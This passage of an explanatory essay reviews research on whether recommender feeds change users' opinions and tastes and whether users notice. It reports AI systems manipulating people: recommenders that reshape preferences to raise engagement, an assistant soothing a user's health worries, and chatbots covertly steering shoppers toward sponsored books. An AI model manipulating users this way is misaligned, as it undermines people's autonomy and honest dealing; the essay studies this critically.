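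Not all of Facebook's results support the pessimists. Kalimeris and colleagues report that, in an experiment on a large video recommender, showing people less potentially objectionable content raised engagement by up to 2%. If feeding an interest always increased engagement, engagement should have fallen.

The system also has to be able to detect that changing users' preferences increases clicks. Six angry videos would provide almost no evidence of this, since reliably distinguishing a click rate of 0.52 from one of 0.5 takes roughly ten thousand views of each kind of video. No single user supplies that many views quickly, but a platform can pool data from millions of users. Later, once the rates are 0.8 and 0.5, about forty views of each kind are enough.

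Many ranking models, including X's, still predict immediate reactions and do not plan sequences of posts, which is the best reason to doubt that the elaborate strategy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation is common. But platforms are training their systems to account for later effects. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards that Pinterest has deployed in several parts of its service. These rewards credit a recommendation for what the person does afterwards, including engaging more deeply in the session and using Pinterest for things beyond their established interests. In A/B tests, the rewards consistently improved measures of engagement and retention. Many of the new interests may be welcome, but Pinterest's gain in engagement does not depend on whether they are.

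Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a recommender that looks further ahead can avoid some kinds of harm but become more likely to cause others. A recommender that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, because the user's loss of trust comes later. Over a longer period, it can learn that clickbait is a mistake. But it also has time to influence people in ways that take many steps, and to make up for any reward it loses in the process. Carroll and colleagues proved a version of this for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will cause the change.

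Longer measurement leads firms to correct harms that eventually make people use a product less, as it did at Google, Facebook and YouTube. But it leads them to reinforce harms that make people use the product more, which is a serious problem for the argument that firms will correct themselves.

Users might protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting, and finds conditions under which they are better off despite seeing less. In the model of *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), users who look far enough ahead can steer an engagement-driven algorithm towards their real interests, but the algorithm steers other users towards its own objective. To protect themselves, people must think beyond the next video and know which influences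 they want to resist, so a user who has already come to like angry videos will see no reason to resist them.

### Which self should judge

People are often glad that their tastes have changed. A woman who learned to love opera at forty doesn't usually think she was a better judge at twenty, when it bored her. If her later approval counts in favour of opera, a defender of the feed can ask why the other user's approval shouldn't count in favour of angry videos. Every number in the example would stay the same if "opera" replaced "angry videos". Carroll and colleagues likewise note that telling a different story about their own examples, with identical mathematics, can make the influence seem desirable.

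Their paper opens with another Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though the outcome would have horrified her at the start.

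Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count. Three of them can be applied directly to the two video feeds:

| Preferences used to judge the feed | 100 calm videos | 100 angry videos |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the start | 50 | 40 |
| The user's at the moment of each video | 50 | 76 |
| The user's at the end | 50 | 80 |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement score each recommendation by the user's preferences at the time, since a click reflects what she wants when she clicks. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one +100, so the total is positive by the third. Scoring every exposure by his final preferences is even more permissive, because his original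 objection no longer counts. A survey that asks people to look back on months of viewing has a similar weakness.

Using the preferences people start with would favour the calm feed in the example, but it is not always safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will push him back towards those beliefs if he changes his mind. Starting preferences can also lead people into lives they hate. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A system that optimised for his starting preferences would turn him into a poet and keep him miserable.

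Four other answers try to limit the system's influence or avoid choosing between selves. A system could:

- use the preferences people would have developed without it, which gives up on helping them improve on that path;
- be forbidden to alter that path at all, which might leave it unable to do anything useful;
- look only one step ahead, which still permits clickbait;
- act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing.

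Requiring unanimity would rule out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it would often rule out everything else too, including some changes that people would later be grateful for.

The remaining answer is to treat one set of preferences as correct, such as those a person would have with full information and plenty of time to think. Franklin and colleagues object that trusting calm reflection is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

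So neither the earlier nor the later self is always the better judge. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if a system knows people's preferences perfectly and its designers care only about users' welfare, the designers must either be very cautious or make contestable moral judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Commercial pressure can only make the problem harder. But their formal model doesn't let people directly state preferences about being influenced, and such preferences may distinguish the opera lover from the viewer of angry videos.

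*Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats change as natural but would limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, relative to how they would otherwise have developed. This limit would rule out a feed that transformed a person's tastes in twenty videos, though it could also slow a welcome introduction to opera. Franklin and colleagues focus instead on how the change came about. They cite an argument that learning and deliberate efforts to change one's own character are acceptable, while hidden methods are wrong because they leave people unable to understand why they want what they want. A woman who went looking for opera and knew what she was trying to learn has a good reason to trust her new taste. A viewer whose feed was testing angry videos on her has less reason to trust hers, even if both give the result five stars.

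## Whether recommenders in use change what people think and want

Simulated users' tastes change because a programmer wrote a rule that changes them. Real people's tastes may be harder to change. In 2021 Freitas-Groff, who doubted that recommenders already in use were changing what their users wanted, asked for evidence of it on the EA Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good. This was a strict test, because the evidence had to show changes in what people want while the information they have stays the same. Most of the relevant experiments have appeared since then, and they measure political opinions much better than wants.

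### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023 X let users choose between its default algorithmic feed, "For You", and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They used the polling firm YouGov to recruit Americans who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, and paid participants to stay on it for about seven weeks and then answer a second survey. Of the 4,965 people who answered the second survey, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

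The study contains two experiments because participants started with different feed settings. Among the 1,206 participants already using the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. Among the 3,759 already using the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched it off with those who kept it. The table gives the difference in percentage points between those who switched and those who stayed.

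| Political attitude after seven weeks | Switched the algorithm on | Switched the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |

Only the three differences in the first column are statistically significant, and they are estimated imprecisely. The 95% confidence interval for the Zelensky question, for example, runs from 1.8 to 13 points. On an index combining all the questions on policy and current news, people who had switched the algorithm on were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group past about one in twenty of the others. The group that switched the algorithm off was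 three times as large, so an equal shift in the opposite direction would have been easy to detect.

Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one. The algorithm does seem to have changed opinions on the issues of that summer. Most of this change was apparently among Republicans and independents, with hardly any among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

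Gauthier and colleagues compared the contents of the two feeds to find out why switching the algorithm on had such different results from switching it off. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more common. Posts by news organisations were 58% less common, and posts by political activists 27% more common. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them.

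Those activists stay in a person's feed after the algorithm is switched off, because the chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, including those found through the algorithm. The researchers worked out what participants' chronological feeds contained, or would have contained, at the end of the experiment. These feeds held 60% more posts by conservative accounts for people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm on than for people who had left it off. This could explain the second column of the table. People who switched the algorithm off still saw posts from the accounts they had followed while it was on, so they had little reason to change their opinions.

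The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak in places. The researchers knew which accounts people followed for only 556 of the participants who started on the chronological feed. Those who switched the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow any conservative account, a difference of about ten people. The experiment also ended with the second survey. The researchers didn't switch the algorithm off again for people whose opinions had just changed and repeat the questions some months later, so it is an inference that the new opinions would last.

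The two groups also differed before the experiment began. About a quarter of participants had chosen to leave the default feed, and they were older, better educated and more likely to use X to follow the news than the rest. Reweighting the sample to even out such differences did not remove the asymmetry. But people who value control might both choose a chronological feed and react differently to losing it, which Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out. Many in this group had presumably used the default feed before, so the experiment probably did not capture their first encounter with an algorithm.

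Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected reactions from four outside experts, who all thought the study rigorous but had reservations about how far its findings extend. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, thinks the algorithm amplified whatever was engaging, which happened to be conservative in that place and year, so it might push users the other way elsewhere. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid notes that X keeps changing its algorithm and that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over a longer period. Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo describes the result as a shift in specific attitudes, well short of mass manipulation.

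### Reranking hostile posts

X's algorithm did not change how people felt about the opposing party, but a different ranking can. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment run during the 2024 US election campaign. In it, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that intercepted their algorithmic feed. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

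The extension did not change anyone's feed for the first three days, when hostile posts made up about a tenth of what people saw. It then reranked some of the feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 participants, it pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which cut the group's exposure to those posts by about nine-tenths. In the other, with 529 participants, it added around eleven hostile posts a day. Each experiment had a control group with an unaltered ranking.

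Participants then rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen less hostility rated it 2.1 points warmer than their control group did, and those who had seen more rated it 2.5 points colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence, but together they are more convincing because two separate experiments moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions. The researchers estimate that each shift equals about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility.

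This experiment shows that the choice of posts can change how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show that X's own ranking makes them more hostile, because the researchers designed the reranking. The result is also compatible with the finding that switching on X's algorithm didn't change affective polarisation. The algorithmic and chronological feeds may have contained similar amounts of hostility, whereas the extension removed nearly all of it.

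A much longer experiment tested whether such effects build up. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They tested five alternative rankings, including one that promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, one that did this and also demoted insults and moral outrage, and one that added news from reliable and politically varied sources. Across all five combined, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. Only two of the rankings had a significant effect on polarisation when analysed separately, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms overall.

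The change after six months was therefore about the same size as the change after one week. If each round of recommendations added a little to the last, as some models assume, the change after six months should have been many times larger. The comparison is inexact because the rankings differed and the extension worked only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones. Still, the pattern looks more like a single small adjustment to a new feed than a self-reinforcing drift. Stray and colleagues suspect that the people they measured had already finished adjusting.

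### Experiments that found little or nothing

The best-known null result comes from the 2020 US election. With Meta's cooperation, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranking to a chronological feed for three months. Political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources became more common on both platforms, and uncivil posts became rarer on Facebook. The users also spent substantially less time on both platforms, but their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

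Facebook's algorithm may have had a political effect that the experiment missed, because the experiment only switched the algorithm off. On X, switching the algorithm off had no effect either, but switching it on did. If Facebook's ranking had already led people to follow certain pages and join certain groups, a chronological feed would have kept showing them those sources. This is only a possibility, because no experiment has switched Facebook's ranking on for people who had been living without it. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, told Marketplace that the result might have been different if the experiment had lasted two years instead of three months, or if it had not taken place at the height of an election, when people were hearing about politics from every direction.

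Experiments on individuals can also miss what happens when a whole platform changes. If everyone's feed became calmer, people might post differently, and so might the politicians and journalists who write for them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) analyses the system-wide effects of a chronological feed and finds that it consistently makes the debate less segregated, an effect that the experiment on X could not have detected. However, segregation here describes the structure of the debate, which can become less segregated without anyone in it thinking differently.

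For YouTube, the most direct test of persuasion is *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built a copy of YouTube's interface, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. Some people got recommendations in which three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others got an even split between the two sides. A typical session lasted 23 minutes.

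The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their views. Among participants who already had firm views, the share of videos watched that favored their own side rose by 6 percentage points for liberals and 12 for conservatives. Almost all the effects on policy attitudes were indistinguishable from zero, except for two small shifts in one of the minimum-wage experiments, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the whole sequence of videos, and a sequence that grew steadily more extreme had no more effect on attitudes than one that didn't. They note that they could not test months or years of viewing, or detect an effect confined to a small group of susceptible people.

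*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested the claim that YouTube's recommender leads people towards extreme videos they would not have found themselves. It used automated accounts that copied the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them viewers of far-right videos. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the first video in the sidebar. On average, these three ended up with less partisan videos than the person had chosen, and the difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan material.

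This is good evidence that YouTube, at least since it changed its algorithm in 2019, was not moving viewers towards the extremes faster than they were going by themselves. It is weaker evidence about where their preferences came from. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap between the real person's choices and the recommendations as that person's own preference, but recommendations the person saw before the experiment may have helped to form it. Experiments with bots can't show whether this happened, because bots have no opinions to change. The same limit applies to *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, which reports that TikTok's recommendations to bots skewed towards Republican videos.

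### Opinions, habits and tastes

Experiments have shown that a feed can change people's political opinions, as measured by surveys. The effects are small, and they have appeared for topical questions and feelings towards the other party, but not for party identification. The experiment on X is the only one described here in which a platform's own ranking, rather than one that researchers designed, shifted political opinions.

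Changes in habits are better established. People used X more with the algorithm on and followed different accounts, and they spent less time on Facebook and Instagram without the usual ranking. There is less evidence about whether recommenders narrow people's habits over the years. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated this using records of purchases on Amazon and listening on the music site Last.fm. The simulated customers sometimes took a recommendation and sometimes chose for themselves, and the recommender regularly retrained on the results. The variety of what each customer consumed fell over time with every type of recommender tested. Some of this decline may come from the set-up, since customers choosing for themselves drew 40% of their options from things they had consumed before.

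People's choices can change without their tastes changing. If a canteen replaces half its salads with pies, people will eat more pies. The participants in the YouTube experiment behaved in much this way. If they had picked videos at random, the slanted recommendations would have raised the share from their own side by about 12 points, because there were more such videos to pick. The actual rises were no larger.

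To detect a change of taste, a researcher has to give two groups different feeds for a while and then offer both the same choices, as Google did with its search advertisements. Liu and colleagues came close to doing this for politics by showing people with moderate views either a liberal or a conservative opening video, then giving some of them an even mix of recommendations. Among those given the mix, people who had started with a conservative video were as likely to choose liberal ones as people who had started with a liberal video. This was the closest to a direct test in these experiments, and it found no change, but one video is too little exposure to tell us much about what a year of viewing might do.

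The new follows on X are harder to classify. Someone who starts following a conservative activist may have acquired a taste for that kind of post, or may only have discovered a taste they already had. The second explanation fits the signs that Republicans and independents moved while Democrats did not. The algorithmic feed also contained fewer news reports and more posts by activists, so people's information changed too. By the strict standard of the question on the EA Forum, a change in what people want remains unproven.

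None of this work shows a recommender shifting users to make them more predictable, as Stuart Russell argued it would. The experiments on people did not measure whether anyone became easier to predict. The closest evidence is the shrinking variety of purchases in the simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues, since a customer who buys fewer kinds of things is easier to predict, but those customers were simulated. Quattrociocchi gave Science Media Centre Spain a simpler explanation of the results on X, which is that the algorithm promoted engaging posts and opinions moved as a by-product. Posts in the algorithmic feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological one. A ranking model that predicts immediate reactions would produce that pattern without modelling how users might change.

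Freitas-Groff's scepticism about a system that deliberately remakes its users has held up fairly well, but the idea that people are too stubborn for a feed to change them at all has not. Whether the change is deliberate or accidental matters less than it seems for users' ability to restrain a recommender, because in both cases they judge the feed by their new opinions.

### What remains after the algorithm is off

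Some effects of a feed seem to end when people leave it, so anyone who dislikes those effects can escape them by switching the feed off. Participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues reported more anger and sadness while scrolling through feeds with extra hostile posts, but this difference had gone by the final survey.

Turning off an algorithmic feed does not remove the accounts a person followed because of it. Suppose a woman tries X's algorithmic feed in July and follows four activists she finds there. In September she notices that she has become angrier about immigration. She dislikes the change, suspects the feed and switches back to the chronological one. X stops ranking the posts she sees, but the four activists still appear in her feed. To undo the influence, she would have to remember which accounts she found through the algorithm and want to unfollow them, which she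 may not want to do if she has come to agree with them.

An option to switch off the algorithm therefore protects people best if they use it before the algorithm has affected them. Few people can do that when the algorithmic feed is the default. When the experiment on X began, three-quarters of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed. A lasting effect also makes the harm harder for researchers and firms to detect. If long-standing users switch the algorithm off and nothing changes, the algorithm may never have influenced them, or its influence may have persisted. To distinguish the two, a platform needs a comparison group that has never used the algorithm, which is hard to assemble once nearly everyone has.

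A recommender's profile of a user can fade much faster than what the user has learned from its recommendations. In a second test, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots with a far-right viewing history switch to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lingered on the home page, and for longer when the bot had a longer history. A viewer can apparently retrain YouTube's sidebar in a few evenings. But the researchers programmed the bots to switch, and a real viewer would have to want different videos first.

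Leaving a platform may affect people's views more than changing its settings does. Gauthier and colleagues point to an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranking, which may be why it had effects that a chronological feed did not. People who deactivate also lose everything else they used the site for.

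## Whether people notice that they are being influenced

The woman who grew angrier about immigration at least suspected that her feed was responsible, but other people might never make that connection. Researchers can rarely test this on a real feed because they don't know how the feed has changed each person. Shopping experiments are easier to interpret because the researchers choose which products to promote and can then check whether shoppers noticed the promotion.

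### A chatbot that sells books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The readers expected to receive the book they chose. Software picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Because this selection was random, sponsored books suited the readers no better than the others, and people unaffected by the promotion would have chosen one about 20% of the time.

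Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The table shows how often people in each condition chose a sponsored book and how well they detected the promotion.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
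| Chatbot listed them first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who had noticed no bias.

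Listing sponsored books first had little effect on what people chose, so failing to notice it mattered little. Persuasion had a large effect, and none of the five models was reliably better at it than the others. In the plain persuasion condition, 61% of people picked a sponsored book, and only about 20% would have done so anyway, so the chatbot must have changed the choices of at least 41%. Only 22% reported any bias. Even if the chatbot changed the choices of everyone in that 22%, it steered at least another 19% without their noticing.

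When people in that condition did become suspicious, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. The chatbots' methods help to explain why it was hard to become suspicious at all. The chatbots praised the sponsored books and described them at greater length, by 67 words on average. But people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had also added caveats about the alternatives or described them flatly. A shopper who reads a dull summary of a good novel has no reason to suspect that it deserved a better one. The link between these tactics and people's choices is only a correlation, because the models picked their own tactics in each conversation.

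The chatbots that tried to hide their persuasion used fewer of these tactics and persuaded a third fewer people to pick a sponsored book than those that didn't, but they were still nearly twice as effective as the search page.

### Satisfied customers

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable differences between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had convinced people they wanted the book, because people who had only gone along with a sales pitch would have given it up more readily. But the rates may also have been similar because the novels the chatbots steered people toward were about as enjoyable as the ones they would otherwise have chosen. This test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

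People who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search page, even when the chatbot had tried to manipulate them. A shop that relied on satisfaction surveys would therefore see no reason to stop the manipulation.

The researchers then told participants about the experiment and which books it had promoted, and offered them the dollar again. In the three persuasion conditions, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Among those who had used the search page, it fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Most people therefore stood by their choice, but a minority objected once they knew about the chatbot's influence. These figures include people who had chosen an unsponsored book, so the reaction may have been stronger among those the chatbot had steered.

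The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The comparison is also slightly weaker because the researchers recruited the two groups a few weeks apart. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people took the label as a fact about the book and did not apply it to the chatbot's arguments. Some chatbots presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The debriefing changed as many minds in this group as in the other persuasion groups, so people apparently learned something new from it. It explained that the chatbot had been trying to change their minds, while the labels showed only that someone had paid to promote a book.

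The experiment was a single session about a cheap product, and a chatbot arguing for a book is a more direct form of influence than a feed ranking posts. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what people notice than about how strongly feeds influence them.

### Noticing is not resisting

More people noticed the influence when they had only two products to compare. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants discussed two products with a shopping assistant before making a hypothetical purchase. The assistant, based on the older model GPT-4, had instructions to steer them subtly towards one product without lying. About 61% said afterwards that it had tried to influence them, and the other 39% had not noticed. Favouritism is probably easier to spot between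 two products than among many books, though asking people whether someone tried to influence them may also prompt some to say yes.

The researchers randomly varied which product the assistant favoured and estimated that about 36% of participants would have switched their choice if it had favoured the other one. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people who had noticed the steering. This supports Ashton and Franklin's view that manipulation can work on someone who knows about it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the assistant may have pushed some people harder, making them more likely both to notice and to give in.

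A customer who notices and objects to a recommender system's steering but buys the product anyway is hard to tell from a satisfied customer in feedback data, because the shop records a sale in both cases. The shop would learn of the objection only if the customer complained, and customers who like what they bought have little reason to complain.

### Why people misjudge their own reasons

Psychologists knew long before recommender systems existed that people are bad at identifying what caused their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings arranged in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that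 people can't observe the process that produces a choice, so they explain it by looking for a plausible reason, much as an outside observer would.

People can also defend a choice they never made. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most swaps, and some justified the choice with features found only in the face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness. The experiment with altered survey answers, which Franklin cites, extended the finding to opinions.

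Recommenders can exploit a related weakness, people's tendency to rate things closer to a predicted rating they have been shown. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people ratings that supposedly predicted how much they would like something. People's own ratings moved towards the displayed number even when the researchers had made it up. This matters for explicit feedback because a system that learns from such ratings takes in some of its own prediction as if it were the user's opinion.

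People's reports still have some value. Someone can be right that a video bored them and wrong about why they clicked on it. Rating an item depends on knowing how one reacted to it, but a complaint that a feed has changed someone's tastes depends on that person knowing what caused their behavior.

### What people know about their feeds

A decade ago many people didn't know their feeds were selective. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, and found that 25 of them believed they were shown everything their friends posted. When they missed a post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. Some concluded that a friend had stopped posting or had chosen not to share things with them. People who make this mistake can be unhappy with what they see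 and still have no complaint about the feed, because they blame themselves or their friends.

The users who knew that Facebook filtered their feed had not been members for longer than those who didn't know, and did not have more friends, but they used the site more actively. They opened it about 27 times a day on average, against 7 for the others, and all of them had adjusted their feed's settings. Many had compared how often different friends appeared in their feed and worked out that something was filtering it.

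The researchers then showed participants their feed beside a list of everything their friends had posted. Many were shocked or angry at first, especially when Facebook had hidden posts by close friends and relatives. By the end of the session, more than half had come to appreciate the filtering, and on average they wanted to change how Facebook treated only 17% of the posts they reviewed. Of the 30 who answered a follow-up message months later, 21 had started trying to influence what the feed showed them, and one had stopped using Facebook.

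Awareness is now much more common. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in its *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025) that 85% of internet users said they knew that algorithms tailored what they saw online, up from 81% a year earlier. This finding is only loosely comparable with the Illinois study, because Eslami and colleagues questioned people in depth, whereas Ofcom relied on what people said they knew.

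People did worse when Ofcom tested a related skill, with only 51% of search engine users able to identify the sponsored links in a page of results. *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical* (Price, 2026) reports a similar gap in Ofcom's next survey, in which 81% said they could recognise advertising but 52% correctly identified paid search results. In the same survey, 89% knew that companies collected their data, but only 31% could identify how. Many people know about these practices in general but don't recognise them when they encounter them.

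It is easier for people to notice that they have spent longer online than they intended than to notice a slow change in their opinions. Someone who meant to stop at ten and looks up at midnight can compare the time with their earlier intention, but a slow change in opinion offers no such comparison. In a 2025 survey of 12- to 17-year-olds in five European countries, 57% said that algorithms caused them to spend more time online than they intended (Lisbon Council, *Attitudes Towards Social Media Algorithms*, 2025). The question named algorithms as the cause, so the answers don't show that respondents had identified it themselves.

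### A change that nobody reported

An experiment by Piccardi and colleagues shows that changes to people's feeds can go unnoticed. A browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down some participants' feeds on X. At the end, the researchers asked whether the extension had affected participants' experience in any way. About 74% said it had not, and the figure was nearly the same whether or not their feeds had been altered. About 4% had noticed more political posts, but they were spread evenly across the groups. The researchers also trained software to guess from the written answers whose feeds had been reranked, and it did no better than chance.

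Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, says in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that users basically couldn't notice the reranking. The time they spent on X and the rates at which they liked and reposted also did not change significantly. So neither their comments nor their clicks would have alerted X to the shift in their feelings about the opposing party.

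An average shift of about two points out of 100 is probably too small for participants to notice in themselves, and they had no unaltered feed to compare with their own. They were also asked about their experience of X, not about their opinions. Those who saw extra hostile posts did notice part of the effect as it happened, rating their anger about five points higher out of 100 in a survey shown in the feed. But they could report being angry without knowing that somebody had rearranged their feed.

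### Users who train their feeds

Many people know, though, that a recommender is learning from them, and they change their behaviour to teach it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they had built and data from 657 participants. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others thought the researchers were studying the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, the researchers told some participants that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened.

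The player in fact chose songs at random, so any difference between the groups had to come from what participants believed. Those who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered most. Participants who expected personal recommendations also rated 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped more songs within the first few seconds. Both older and younger participants adapted their behavior.

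About 47% said they did something similar on real platforms. This figure is rough because the question gave examples of such behaviour, and the researchers classified the answers using ChatGPT, which produced widely varying totals between runs. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated in order to hear similar bands. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, browsed privately, or kept several YouTube accounts so that a friend's link wouldn't affect their recommendations. In *Forced Feed 2026* (2026), a separate British survey by the campaign group Cybersmile, half of respondents said they had tried to change their algorithm after seeing harmful or unwanted content.

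Users who train a recommender through their choice of clicks can benefit both themselves and the platform. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) gives a theoretical example of someone who enjoys a few comedy videos outside their usual tastes but avoids clicking on them, so that the platform won't draw the wrong conclusion. Both end up better off than if the user had clicked on everything they liked.

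This is the best evidence against the view that users are helpless. It also shows that some people think about how a feed might limit them in future. One participant in the music experiment didn't want an algorithm to hold them to their current tastes, because "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow". This person was acting on something close to a meta-preference.

Still, most of the behaviour that Cen and colleagues describe is meant to correct the system's model of the user, and users can do that without noticing how the system has influenced them. The football fan whose feed drew him into betting may be very good at training it. If he now enjoys tipsters' videos, he will use that skill to get more of them.

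### What users need to know

Most people now know that feeds adapt to them. Far fewer can know how a particular feed ranks posts, since firms keep changing the weights, and users mostly guess. Hardly anyone can reliably know how a feed has changed them.

People can make everyday complaints, such as tapping "not interested" on golf videos that bore them, without knowing how a recommender system works. But to train a feed deliberately, they have to know that it adapts, and they do better if they also know which actions affect it.

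People can object to a change in their opinions or tastes only if they know that it has happened and that the feed contributed to it. Knowing how the ranking works is not enough. A user could understand every weight in X's published code and still be unable to tell whether her views on immigration would have been different without the feed.

Experiments can partly fill this gap by comparing groups, but they measure only an average effect. A user who reads that a certain ranking makes people two points colder towards the other party still doesn't know whether it has affected her. Readers in the bookshop experiment learned something more specific when the researchers told them which books the chatbot had promoted, and some changed their minds. A platform that had run a similar test on its feed could tell users which posts it had promoted and why, but not what each of them would otherwise have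 thought.

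## Whether feeds respond when users object

To test whether a feed responds to objections, researchers press buttons such as "not interested" and count the unwanted videos that follow. Their results differ widely, probably because they use the buttons in different ways.

### Mozilla's experiment on YouTube

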